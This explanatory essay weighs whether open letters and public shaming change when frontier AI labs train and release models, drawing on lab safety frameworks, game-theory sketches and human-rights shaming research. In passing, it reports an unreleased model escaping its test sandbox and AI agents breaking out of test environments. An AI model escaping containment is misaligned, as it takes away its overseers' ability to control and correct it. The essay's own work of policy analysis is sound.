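# Can Open Letters and Public Shaming Change When AI Labs Release Their Models?

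## Release decisions, open letters and what counts as an effect

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public usually encounters a finished model as a chatbot, a coding tool or a service that other companies pay to build on. The release decision is the lab's earlier choice of whether to make the model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. The lab's executives make this decision, though laws increasingly constrain it.

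Critics outside the labs, and sometimes inside them, try to influence these decisions by writing open letters, which are public statements with named signatories that ask a company, an industry or a government to act. Signatories of the best-known letter, in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Lab employees wrote another open letter in July 2026. Such letters are often a form of naming and shaming, which means trying to change an actor's conduct by publicly identifying it as breaking a norm. The signatories cannot order a lab to do anything, but they can apply reputational pressure, which is the prospect of losing customers, staff, investors or political goodwill because of public criticism.

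In this debate, a critic who demands a pause and a company that announces pacing may mean quite different things. A pause is a temporary stop, and it matters what stops, since a lab can pause training and keep selling its existing models. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development without stopping it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "pacing the frontier" to mean joint action by the labs, together with government measures, so that safety keeps up with capabilities.

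To find out whether public criticism, especially open letters, changes when and how frontier labs train and release their models, researchers have to compare what a lab did with what it would have done if there had been no letter. This is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

### Where a lab can slow down

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the same few people make most of the decisions described below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for its models' most dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person they designate, then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

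Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. Changing a decision therefore requires persuading very few people, though thousands may read an open letter.

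Both documents are safety frameworks, which are written rules that tie a lab's precautions to its test results. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared several labs' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause development or deployment.

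**Starting a training run.** A lab can postpone a planned run or make it smaller. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work this early, before the final training run, to keep the burden of that work down. Outsiders rarely learn that a run has been delayed or made smaller, because they rarely knew it was planned. But in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was on hold while the company used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

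A lab can also stop a training run partway. OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model opens a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for High models and during development for Critical ones. It has committed to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

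The August statement also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) traced the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the sealed environment where a lab tests a model. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. But it described full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

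**Internal use.** Employees and their AI agents can use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than the models it has already publicly analysed. Internal use makes release dates a poor guide to the pace of development, because a lab that delays a release by three months may use the model during that time to build the next one.

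In a **limited release**, a lab opens the model to only some users. OpenAI lists identity checks, usage caps and gradual widening of access among its possible safeguards. But a company may restrict access for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 tier because demand for its model Astra had strained its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

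**General release** is the decision most people mean when they talk about a delay. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff compile the test results into one report and the planned safeguards into another. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without first taking further measures.

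The public sees this process mainly through the system card, in which a lab reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI publishes its cards at launch, so each card explains a decision that executives have already made. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that these reports go beyond system cards by assessing overall risk and giving the company's reasons for continuing. GovAI adds that Anthropic can use them to signal that it considers the risk across the industry unacceptable, even as it proceeds.

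A threshold may not delay a release for long. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model, in cybersecurity. The designation required stronger safeguards, but by ten days later Astra was on the market, and demand for it was high enough to cause the shortage of computing capacity.

A lab can withdraw a model after release by restricting or removing it. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, which is much weaker than a commitment to withdraw the model. By this point, customers have built their own work on the product and will complain loudly if it disappears. A lab that has let people download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get the copies back.

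### Four things a letter may change

An open letter may change what a company says, what it publishes, how it releases a model, or when it releases it. Some of these changes are much harder for a company to make than others, so counting them all as "impact" will overrate letters that only produced a polite reply.

Talking is the easiest response, since an executive can acknowledge concerns, praise the signatories and promise to reflect without changing a release date. Publishing is harder because staff have to run tests and write up the results, which may embarrass the company. Still, the lab makes most of the decisions about what to disclose. Anthropic, for instance, reserves the right to redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its Risk Reports, though it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. The law also requires some publication. OpenAI maintains its governance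 framework and files model reports partly because California and the European Union expect them, so a campaign for more documentation may produce only what a lab already had to provide.

Changing how a lab releases a model can cost it significant money. New safeguards use computing power that could have served customers or trained the next model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Tighter access rules also turn paying users away.

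Delay is usually the most expensive option. A lab that waits loses revenue while still paying for staff and data centres. It may also lose ground to competitors, and because how much it loses depends on what they do in the meantime, the total cost is hard to predict. Anthropic argues on safety grounds that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, though it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop.

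Anthropic also attaches more conditions to the promises that would be harder to keep. It commits to publishing Risk Reports whatever its rivals do, but it commits to delaying a model only in two cases, both of which require that it has, or is about to have, a model capable of automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own, it will delay to match their precautions. Outside these cases it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. OpenAI similarly allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall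 risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

The distinction between how and when a lab releases a model is blurry in practice. Building a safeguard takes time, and a staged release delays access for everyone in the later stages. Easier changes also have some value. For example, regulators and critics can use a lab's published test results to challenge its next release. But a letter that only leads a lab to add a paragraph to a system card hasn't slowed anything down, so it is not evidence that letters can delay releases.

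### How to tell whether the letter did it

Suppose an invented lab, Northlight, plans to release a model on 1 May. On 10 April, four thousand researchers publish a letter urging it to wait. On 20 April, Northlight postpones the launch, saying it takes safety concerns seriously, and it releases the model on 12 June. Newspapers report that the letter caused a six-week delay.

In this example, Northlight's engineers had also found a fault on 20 March that exposed customers' private data, which nobody outside the company knew. The repair was always going to last until 12 June, so the model would have come out on the same day without the letter. The letter therefore had no effect on timing, even though every public fact fits the newspapers' story. But if the repair would have been finished by 29 May, and Northlight spent the remaining time on outside tests that the signatories had demanded, the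 letter caused two of the six weeks of delay.

Real cases seldom come with the hidden fact supplied. What an outsider can do is put five tests to the evidence.

Whether a letter could have caused a delay depends on when the company made the decision, and companies announce decisions late. Northlight announced its delay after the letter was published but had decided on it before. A letter can also influence a decision made before its publication, because executives may hear of it while it is still gathering signatures, particularly if their own staff are signing, and act early to reduce its impact.

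A change at a lab is stronger evidence that an open letter had an effect when it closely matches what the signatories asked for. Postponing a product, for example, only loosely matches a demand to halt training. Coincidence is harder to believe if the lab commissions the particular outside test the signatories requested, unless it had already planned the test or the law required it.

A company's public explanation of a release decision is evidence of what it wants people to believe. The company may leave out its critics to avoid encouraging them, or thank them for a decision it made for other reasons. OpenAI attributed the August 2026 slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Internal messages or sworn testimony would be stronger evidence than any such statement, as would consistent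 accounts from employees who disagree with one another about the letter.

A lab that gives up revenue or computing power is probably doing more than managing its image. The sacrifice shows that the change was serious, but not what caused it. A company might accept a 20% monitoring overhead because critics shamed it or because a break-in frightened it.

Other possible explanations for a change in a lab's release plans include security incidents, government demands, thresholds in the lab's own framework, chip shortages, ordinary engineering trouble and a competitor's launch date. Several often occur at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked in September 2026 about a possible voluntary slowdown across the labs, Siddiqui reported that this came amid warnings from former researchers, resignations, disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments, and a shortage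 of computing capacity. The effects of these are hard to separate because some may have caused others. If the breakouts prompted both the warnings and the talk of slowing down, the two would appear together even if nobody at OpenAI had listened to the warnings.

If the evidence shows that a lab made its decision before anyone there knew of the letter, the letter did not influence that decision. Passing the other four tests only makes influence more likely. The tests are also better at exposing false credit than at finding hidden effects. If a lab quietly drops a risky plan for fear of criticism, there is no postponed date for anyone to notice, and a letter that sways a legislator may take years to affect a release. Causes can also combine, as when a security incident makes a delay possible and a letter makes it politically easier to choose. In such a case it makes little sense to look for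 a single cause, but one can still ask how much sooner, or with how much less care, the lab would have gone ahead if nobody had written.

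## How public criticism becomes a cost, and why rivals matter

An open letter costs a lab money only if somebody acts on it, for example if a customer cancels a contract, an engineer resigns, an investor sells, or a legislator drafts a bill. Executives deciding whether to hold back a model have to guess how likely these reactions are and how much they would hurt, then compare that with what the lab would lose by waiting. Most probably do this by instinct, but writing the comparison out as a sum shows where a letter can make a difference.

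### The sum a lab has to do

A delay pays when:

*avoided reputational loss + avoided accident loss > forgone revenue + ground lost to rivals*

Forgone revenue is what the lab would have earned from the model during the wait. Ground lost to rivals is the longer-lasting damage, such as customers who choose a competitor's product and stay with it. Accident loss is the chance that the model does harm, multiplied by what that harm would cost the lab.

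Reputational loss works the same way, except that several audiences can impose it. The expected loss from each audience, whether customers, staff, investors or lawmakers, is the chance that they act on the criticism multiplied by the damage if they do. The total should include only losses that the delay would prevent. If critics would be just as angry about a release in June as about one in May, waiting until June wouldn't reduce the loss.

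Take Northlight, the invented lab from the previous section, with a fresh set of invented figures in millions of dollars. A four-week delay would cost it 200 in revenue and 100 in ground lost, so 300 in all. To keep things simple, the accident loss is zero and investors do not react. Releasing on time carries these risks:

| Reaction | Chance | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
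| Staff resign | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| Lawmakers pass a costly new law | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total | | | 165 |

Since 165 is less than 300, Northlight releases the model. If an accident at another company raised the chance of a new law from 1% to 5%, the expected loss from lawmakers would rise to 500 and the total to 565, so Northlight would delay.

A letter's effect is only the change it makes in these chances. Suppose a letter raises the customers' figure to 3% and the staff's to 10%, and adds half a percentage point to the chance of a law. Together, these changes add 95 million to the total. Before the accident, the total rises from 165 million to 260 million, and Northlight still releases on time. After the accident, it rises from 565 million to 660 million, but Northlight would have delayed at 565 million anyway. The letter would have changed the decision only if Northlight had already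 been close to delaying, for instance if the chance of a law had been 2% and the total 265 million.

In this example, a letter that appeared in a quiet month closed 95 million of the 135 million gap between Northlight and a delay, though such letters are easy to dismiss.

The figures also show why an unlikely threat can matter more than a likely one. Lawmakers are the least likely to act, yet they account for most of the 165. Doubling the chance that customers leave would add 40, while raising the chance of a law by one percentage point would add 100. Real labs will have different numbers, but where a new law would cost far more than a boycott, a letter may affect a lab mainly through people who aren't its customers.

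### What campaigners can offer and threaten

Economists who study activist campaigns against companies make much the same comparison. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) treats a campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the firm complies, and a threatened harm if it refuses. The firm gives in when the reward plus the avoided harm at least equals the profit it would sacrifice, which for Northlight is 300 million. People who sign an open letter can rarely offer much reward beyond praise, so the threatened harm has to make up nearly all of that amount.

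In this theory, activists do not know in advance whether a firm will respond to pressure. The more likely they think it is, the more they demand and the more harm they threaten. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the threatened harm is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the firm is responsive. If activists raise their estimate from 50% to 80%, the harm they threaten quadruples, while the reward they offer stays the same. A lab that has given way before, or that advertises its concern for safety, is therefore an attractive target. It also has a reason to look stubborn, and might refuse an easy request that it would otherwise have granted, to avoid inviting another.

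A firm can try to prevent a campaign by improving its conduct first. According to Baron and Diermeier, this works only if the activists can credibly promise to leave the firm alone afterwards, or if they target another firm instead. Otherwise they can treat the improvement as the new starting point and ask for more. The same problem arises during a campaign. A firm that expects a concession to bring bigger demands will fight, while a responsive firm that trusts the activists to stop will concede at once. This favours letters with a narrow, finite request, although thousands of signatories with no common leadership can hardly promise that none of them will make further demands.

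Campaigners can also make it easier for labs to comply. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten a harmful campaign, from cooperative ones, who use their expertise to find changes that bring benefits. AI researchers are unusually well placed to do both. Someone who signs a letter demanding outside tests may also be able to run them, which would shorten the delay to a model's release.

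Campaigning may have some of its effect before any campaign starts. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, note that activists most often hurt firms by damaging their reputations, which affects sales, recruitment and access to capital. In their model, a firm that faces an activist does more to limit the harm it causes than it otherwise would, to protect itself against a fall in reputation. If labs behave like this, some of the precautions they take before anyone complains are a response to pressure.

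### Whether bad headlines hurt AI companies

The theory holds only if companies fear criticism, and interviews suggest that they do. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023. They asked what had led each company to put more effort into responsible AI, by which they mainly meant fairness, ethics and bias. Every participant named the fear of bad press, while good press was a much weaker motivator. Six said it was useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures to show to sceptical colleagues.

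The fear does not always improve conduct. One participant's company kept quiet about its work on responsible AI because it worried that journalists would find fault with the work. The same participant described a compromise called a time-box, in which a team postpones a launch by a fixed number of weeks and must show it is working on the problem in the meantime. Teams accepted this because they knew when it would end, which fits Baron and Diermeier's point about limited demands.

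*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 12 interviews about public involvement in the work of commercial AI labs, includes a much less encouraging account. An employee of a large AI company said that five years of headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue", and that "all the AI companies just look at each other".

Both accounts could be true. Executives may fear a rare disaster that has not yet happened to them, and a 1% chance of a ruinous law would not affect revenue in most years. Or bad press may secure small budgets for ethics teams without affecting anything the company cares about more. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees doubted that any company would care much about responsible AI "until it starts hurting their wallets". Most of their participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and entertainment, and neither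 set of interviews was about the timing of frontier releases. The interviews are decent evidence that staff can use the fear of criticism in an internal argument, but weak evidence that it changes when a model is launched.

Companies' statements to investors are another guide to which harms they expect to cost them money. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these disclosures with public records of harm caused by AI. Of 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company that had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and checked the models'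 work against a human coder. They then looked at whether each company had warned investors about the type of harm that occurred.

In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next report. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on who can hold the company to account. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can complain, sue or leave, but hardly anyone has an individual claim against a company for damaging public debate.

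If that is right, critics who warn of harm to society as a whole start at a disadvantage. The harm may be enormous, but it adds almost nothing to a lab's own expected losses until a government or court makes the lab pay for it. Companies do revise their views of what could cost them money. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, though, the share since the start of 2024 was still 96%.

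Companies seldom said anything specific in response to incidents, and they reported fewer than 2% of them themselves. Some did change their products. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the disclosures.

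The filings are an imperfect measure of companies' fear. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, and a firm as large as Alphabet can leave out a harm because it is small relative to its revenue. The sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Criticism also has to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which developers choose whether to pay extra to make a product safe, and users can consult a news outlet before adopting it. The outlet identifies safe and unsafe products correctly with probability *q*. If all users follow its advice, a safe product wins a given user with probability *q* and an unsafe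 one with probability 1 − *q*. Safety therefore pays only if its cost is less than (2*q* − 1) times the value of winning the user. A developer will spend up to 80% of that value on safety if the outlet is right 90% of the time, but nothing if the outlet is right half the time.

In their simulations, safe development collapsed when reporting was too unreliable, or when safety or good information cost too much. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds that commentators need incentives too, because factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases when they gain little by being right and lose little by being wrong. A letter that condemns careful and careless labs equally has the same weakness as the coin-tossing outlet, because it gives neither kind of lab a reason to change.

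### Two labs in a race

Northlight expected to lose 100 million to rivals on the assumption that they would not slow down. If they slowed down too, much of that cost would disappear, but each rival also risks losing out to competitors if it slows down alone.

Suppose Northlight has one rival, Southmere, which is also invented. Each lab can slow down or race. In the table, higher numbers are better, and Northlight's result is listed first.

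| | Southmere slows | Southmere races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northlight slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Northlight races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Southmere slows, Northlight gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Southmere races, Northlight gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Northlight therefore gains one point by racing whatever Southmere does, and Southmere faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the real labs in July 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees who signed that month's letter argued that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

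Suppose public criticism penalises any lab that races. Racing is better by exactly one point, so a penalty below 1 leaves both labs racing, with lower scores. A penalty above 1 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. If both labs face such a penalty, both slow and get 3 points each. Neither incurs the penalty, so both end up better off than before the criticism. An executive who would resent a campaign against their own company might therefore sincerely welcome one against the whole industry.

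Criticism rarely affects labs equally, however. Suppose Northlight would lose 1.5 points in reputation by racing, while Southmere would lose none because its customers and staff do not care. Northlight slows and gets 1, since racing would leave it with only 0.5. Southmere races and gets 4. The letter has succeeded in changing what one lab did, but the lab less sensitive to criticism now has the lead. If Southmere is also less careful, the signatories may have made matters worse.

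Researchers disagree about how well this game describes the real labs. The game's outcome depends only on the order of the payoffs, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that order for the race to artificial general intelligence. It argues that people who favour racing overestimate the gains and understate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. On that view, slowing down can be in an actor's own interest, and critics need to correct a mistake more than they need to punish labs.

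A shared danger can also change firms' incentives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting mutual restraint is not. If it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. A letter might matter most in this middle range, because it could persuade each lab that the others take the danger seriously, even if no lab lost a customer over it.

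Competition is the larger obstacle to delay in a model by Gan (2026). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares three racing labs with three labs under a common rule. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule, the labs take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. Before accepting another month of delay, a racing lab requires 33 times the risk reduction that a coordinated industry would, and about nine-tenths of that requirement comes from the contest for commercial leadership. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

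Even so, the model offers a way to check Northlight's figure for ground lost. In Gan's version of the contest, when a lab falls one month behind two evenly matched rivals, its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 31.7%. If leadership were worth $100 billion, that month would cost about $1.6 billion, far more than the $100 million in the example, and no plausible boycott would outweigh it. But Gan's figure is for a month of lost research, and a lab can continue its research while it postpones a release. Postponing a release should therefore set a lab back much less than pausing training for as long, so a letter asking for a later release needs less pressure behind it than one asking for a pause.

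### Promising to slow down if others do

A lab under pressure from both critics and rivals can make a conditional pledge, a promise to slow down if its competitors do the same. In the two-lab game, the pledge protects Northlight from slowing alone and getting 1. If both labs make the pledge and each can see what the other is doing, either both slow and get 3 or both race and get 2, so slowing is the obvious choice. Anthropic's conditional commitment to match its competitors' precautions is roughly this kind of pledge.

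Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether labs would keep such promises. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But in his model each lab picks one level of research effort and sticks to it, so nobody can punish a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, and the threat of a future race can keep both slow now. Which conclusion applies depends on how quickly labs would notice that a competitor had broken its word.

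At present, rivals might not notice cheating for months, because so much happens before a release. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer capabilities stay hidden, the more tempting it is to cheat, because a cheating lab can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but their statements alone did nothing to solve this problem. The White House accord that several of them signed later that month provides for safety audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

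A conditional pledge is also a convenient answer to a critical letter, because it sounds like agreement but requires nothing of the lab until its rivals comply. A lab that expects them never to comply can promise anything. A sincere lab would specify what its competitors have to do, and would let outsiders inspect its own training so that those competitors could rely on its word. Signatories could ask every lab to take both steps at the same time. This is a smaller request than a pause, and no lab would have to slow down before its rivals to grant it.

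## When naming and shaming changes what governments do

Political scientists have studied the shaming of governments for decades, and they have far more cases to work with than the AI industry offers. They can compare more than a hundred countries and check whether those accused of torture or election-rigging behaved better afterwards. A government under criticism, like an AI lab, has to weigh what it would lose by giving in against what it might lose by refusing.

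### The boomerang pattern

The best-known theory of how such criticism works comes from Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). Local activists who are blocked by their own government turn to international organisations, which persuade foreign governments or bodies such as the United Nations to put pressure on that government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern, because the complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force.

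Some evidence supports each step. Meernik, Aloisi and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human Rights Organizations on Naming and Shaming Campaigns*, found that countries with more human rights groups attract more of Amnesty International's "urgent actions", public appeals for particular people at risk. Foreign governments seem to respond too. According to Murdie and Peksen (2013), in *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, campaigning by rights groups makes sanctions against repressive governments more likely, mostly because of the information the groups produce. Peterson, Murdie and Asal (2018), in *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States*, found that shaming increases the damage that abuses do to a country's trade. Criticism can therefore lead to economic losses, though a government may accept them and carry on.

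Activists no longer depend on distant organisations as much as they did in the 1990s. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes Mayan beekeepers who worked with local businesses and used the Mexican courts against a multinational company. It also describes campaigners in Rio de Janeiro who worked with Brazilian unions and professional associations against pollution by the national oil company. Both groups chose partners who mattered to the audience they wanted to influence, which is probably the most useful part of the theory for anyone writing to an AI lab.

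### Why simple comparisons mislead

Critics tend to write about governments that behave badly. Suppose one country scores 7 on a scale of abuse from 0 to 8 and another scores 2, and Amnesty criticises only the first. A year later the first has fallen to 6 and the second is still at 2. A comparison of the two would show four more points of abuse in the shamed country, even though it was the only one to improve.

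Comparing each country with its own past solves part of this selection problem, but critics also respond to changes within a country. If they speak up at the start of a crackdown, the abuse will probably get worse whatever they say, and if they speak up at the peak, the abuse will probably ease anyway and they may get credit they don't deserve.

Criticism also depends on more than the severity of abuses. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton points out that eleven countries had the worst score for political terror in 2000, but only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among the targets of Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns that year. The United Kingdom and the United States were also targets, while North Korea was not. Earlier research she cites found that Amnesty reported more on powerful countries and on those whose abuses had Western help. Park, in *The Politics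 of Naming and Shaming*, found that some rights groups report too much on well-behaved states and too little on bad ones. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of criticism from the effects of whatever led critics to pick a country.

### What the statistics show

Hafner-Burton's study covers 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Each country gets a yearly score from 0 to 3 for how many of three sources criticised it: Amnesty, the press (*Newsweek* and *The Economist*), and the UN Commission on Human Rights. The outcomes are political terror, which includes killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and violations of political rights, such as election rigging. Her main regressions relate each year's abuses to the previous year's criticism, controlling for the country's earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars, treaties and system of government.

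Terror rose slightly, but statistically significantly, after criticism from Amnesty. The estimate implies that going from the least Amnesty publicity in the data to the most would raise the following year's terror score by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 8. If publicity stayed that high for many years, the total increase would be about 0.4 points. The index of all three sources had no significant relationship with overall terror a year later, but when Hafner-Burton examined types of terror separately, torture and disappearances both increased. Five years after shaming, terror was higher and violations of political rights were lower. After ten years, neither difference was significant.

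To deal with selection more directly, Hafner-Burton used instruments, factors that affect how much criticism a country receives but should have no other connection to its abuses. Her instruments for terror were the size of the country's armed forces and the share of votes it skipped in the UN General Assembly. With this method, the increase in terror was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the improvement in political rights was only borderline significant. She acknowledges that the instruments for terror were weak, and it is hard to believe that the size of an army has nothing to do with repression. When she compared each of 40 countries with its own record over time, the improvement in political rights disappeared.

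The study is therefore good evidence that shaming did not generally reduce terror, but poor evidence that shaming increased it. Hafner-Burton notes that a shamed government might use more terror than before but still less than it would have without the criticism.

Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, asked whether the effect of shaming depends on who else joins in. They used a database of Reuters reports that records who did what to whom, such as a demand that Human Rights Watch made of the Macedonian government. Their sample had about 130 countries and 1,300 yearly observations between 1992 and 2004. They report in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* that criticism by international rights groups made no difference by itself. Governments respected people's physical safety more when the criticism was combined with a strong presence of rights groups inside the country, or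 with pressure from other states, international bodies or prominent outsiders. The effect was larger when local groups and outside pressure were both present. Outside pressure mattered more than local groups, and improvement was likely under heavy outside pressure even where there were no local groups.

These figures fit the boomerang pattern, but selection could explain some of the result. Foreign governments may prefer to join a campaign when the target already looks ready to give in, and rights groups find it easier to operate in countries that are becoming freer. In either case, the presence of allies would be a sign of coming improvement as well as a cause of it. The data also include only criticism that Reuters chose to report.

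Matthew Krain's *J'Accuse!* (2012) found that genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) became less severe after criticism from Amnesty, the Western press and the UN commission. Krain studied only atrocities already under way, so every government in the sample is among the worst offenders. This removes the crudest form of the selection problem, but timing is still a problem because the press may pay most attention when the killing is at its height.

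In *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012), Hendrix and Wong used Western press reports and Amnesty's urgent actions to compare shaming across types of government. Human rights improved after shaming in autocracies, but stayed the same or got worse in democracies and in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features. They found the same split when they tested civil liberties instead. They argue that a foreign report adds little where opposition parties and a fairly free press already report abuses. In an autocracy, it may reveal something that few people knew, so the ruler has more to fear from it.

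Critics may shame autocracies and democracies at different moments, which could create the same contrast, and dividing countries by regime does not rule this out. Hafner-Burton's results offer only limited support for the contrast. In her data, too, the estimated effect of shaming on terror was worse in democracies, but the difference was not significant. In other countries the effect was almost exactly zero, with no sign of the improvement in autocracies that Hendrix and Wong report.

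These studies measure different kinds of abuse, count different kinds of criticism and cover different years, so they don't strictly contradict one another. Snyder (2019) calls the findings mixed and the causes hard to sort out, which seems fair. Other researchers are more pessimistic. Terman, for example, argues in Public Seminar that shaming often provokes a backlash. Murdie and Davis's result looks most useful for AI because it concerns the critics' allies rather than the type of regime being criticized.

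### Improving on one practice and worsening on another

Nigeria under General Sani Abacha, who seized power in November 1993, shows how a government can respond to shaming without giving up what its critics condemn. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch published dozens of reports on his regime, and the UN passed resolutions against it. In 1995, despite American and European pressure, Abacha hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against the oil industry's damage to the Niger Delta. He clearly cared about the criticism, because his government issued a book and a video called *Not in Our Character* and organised supposedly spontaneous rallies. It also held local elections but terrorised citizens to keep them from voting.

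Hafner-Burton calls this strategic behaviour. Holding an election is a visible concession, and violence against voters stops it from threatening the ruler. Someone who tracked only whether Nigeria held elections would have recorded progress and missed the violence.

A government can show the same pattern without being cynical. Olusegun Obasanjo, who became Nigeria's president after the return to civilian rule, opened investigations into past abuses, dismissed senior military and customs officials and began to restructure the police. Political rights improved dramatically. But ethnic and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few months of the transition, and he could not disarm the groups involved. Changing laws was easier than stopping violence by people he did not control. Hafner-Burton cannot statistically separate cynicism from this lack of control, but she thinks both operated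 in Nigeria.

An AI lab's closest equivalent to holding an election is publishing a document. Suppose critics tell Northlight that it is releasing a model too soon. Northlight can write a longer system card, announce an advisory panel and keep the same release date. If the staff who write the card would otherwise have been testing the model, the lab may become more transparent but less careful. The lab could also postpone the public launch but let more of its own engineers use the model, which would satisfy critics who watch only release dates.

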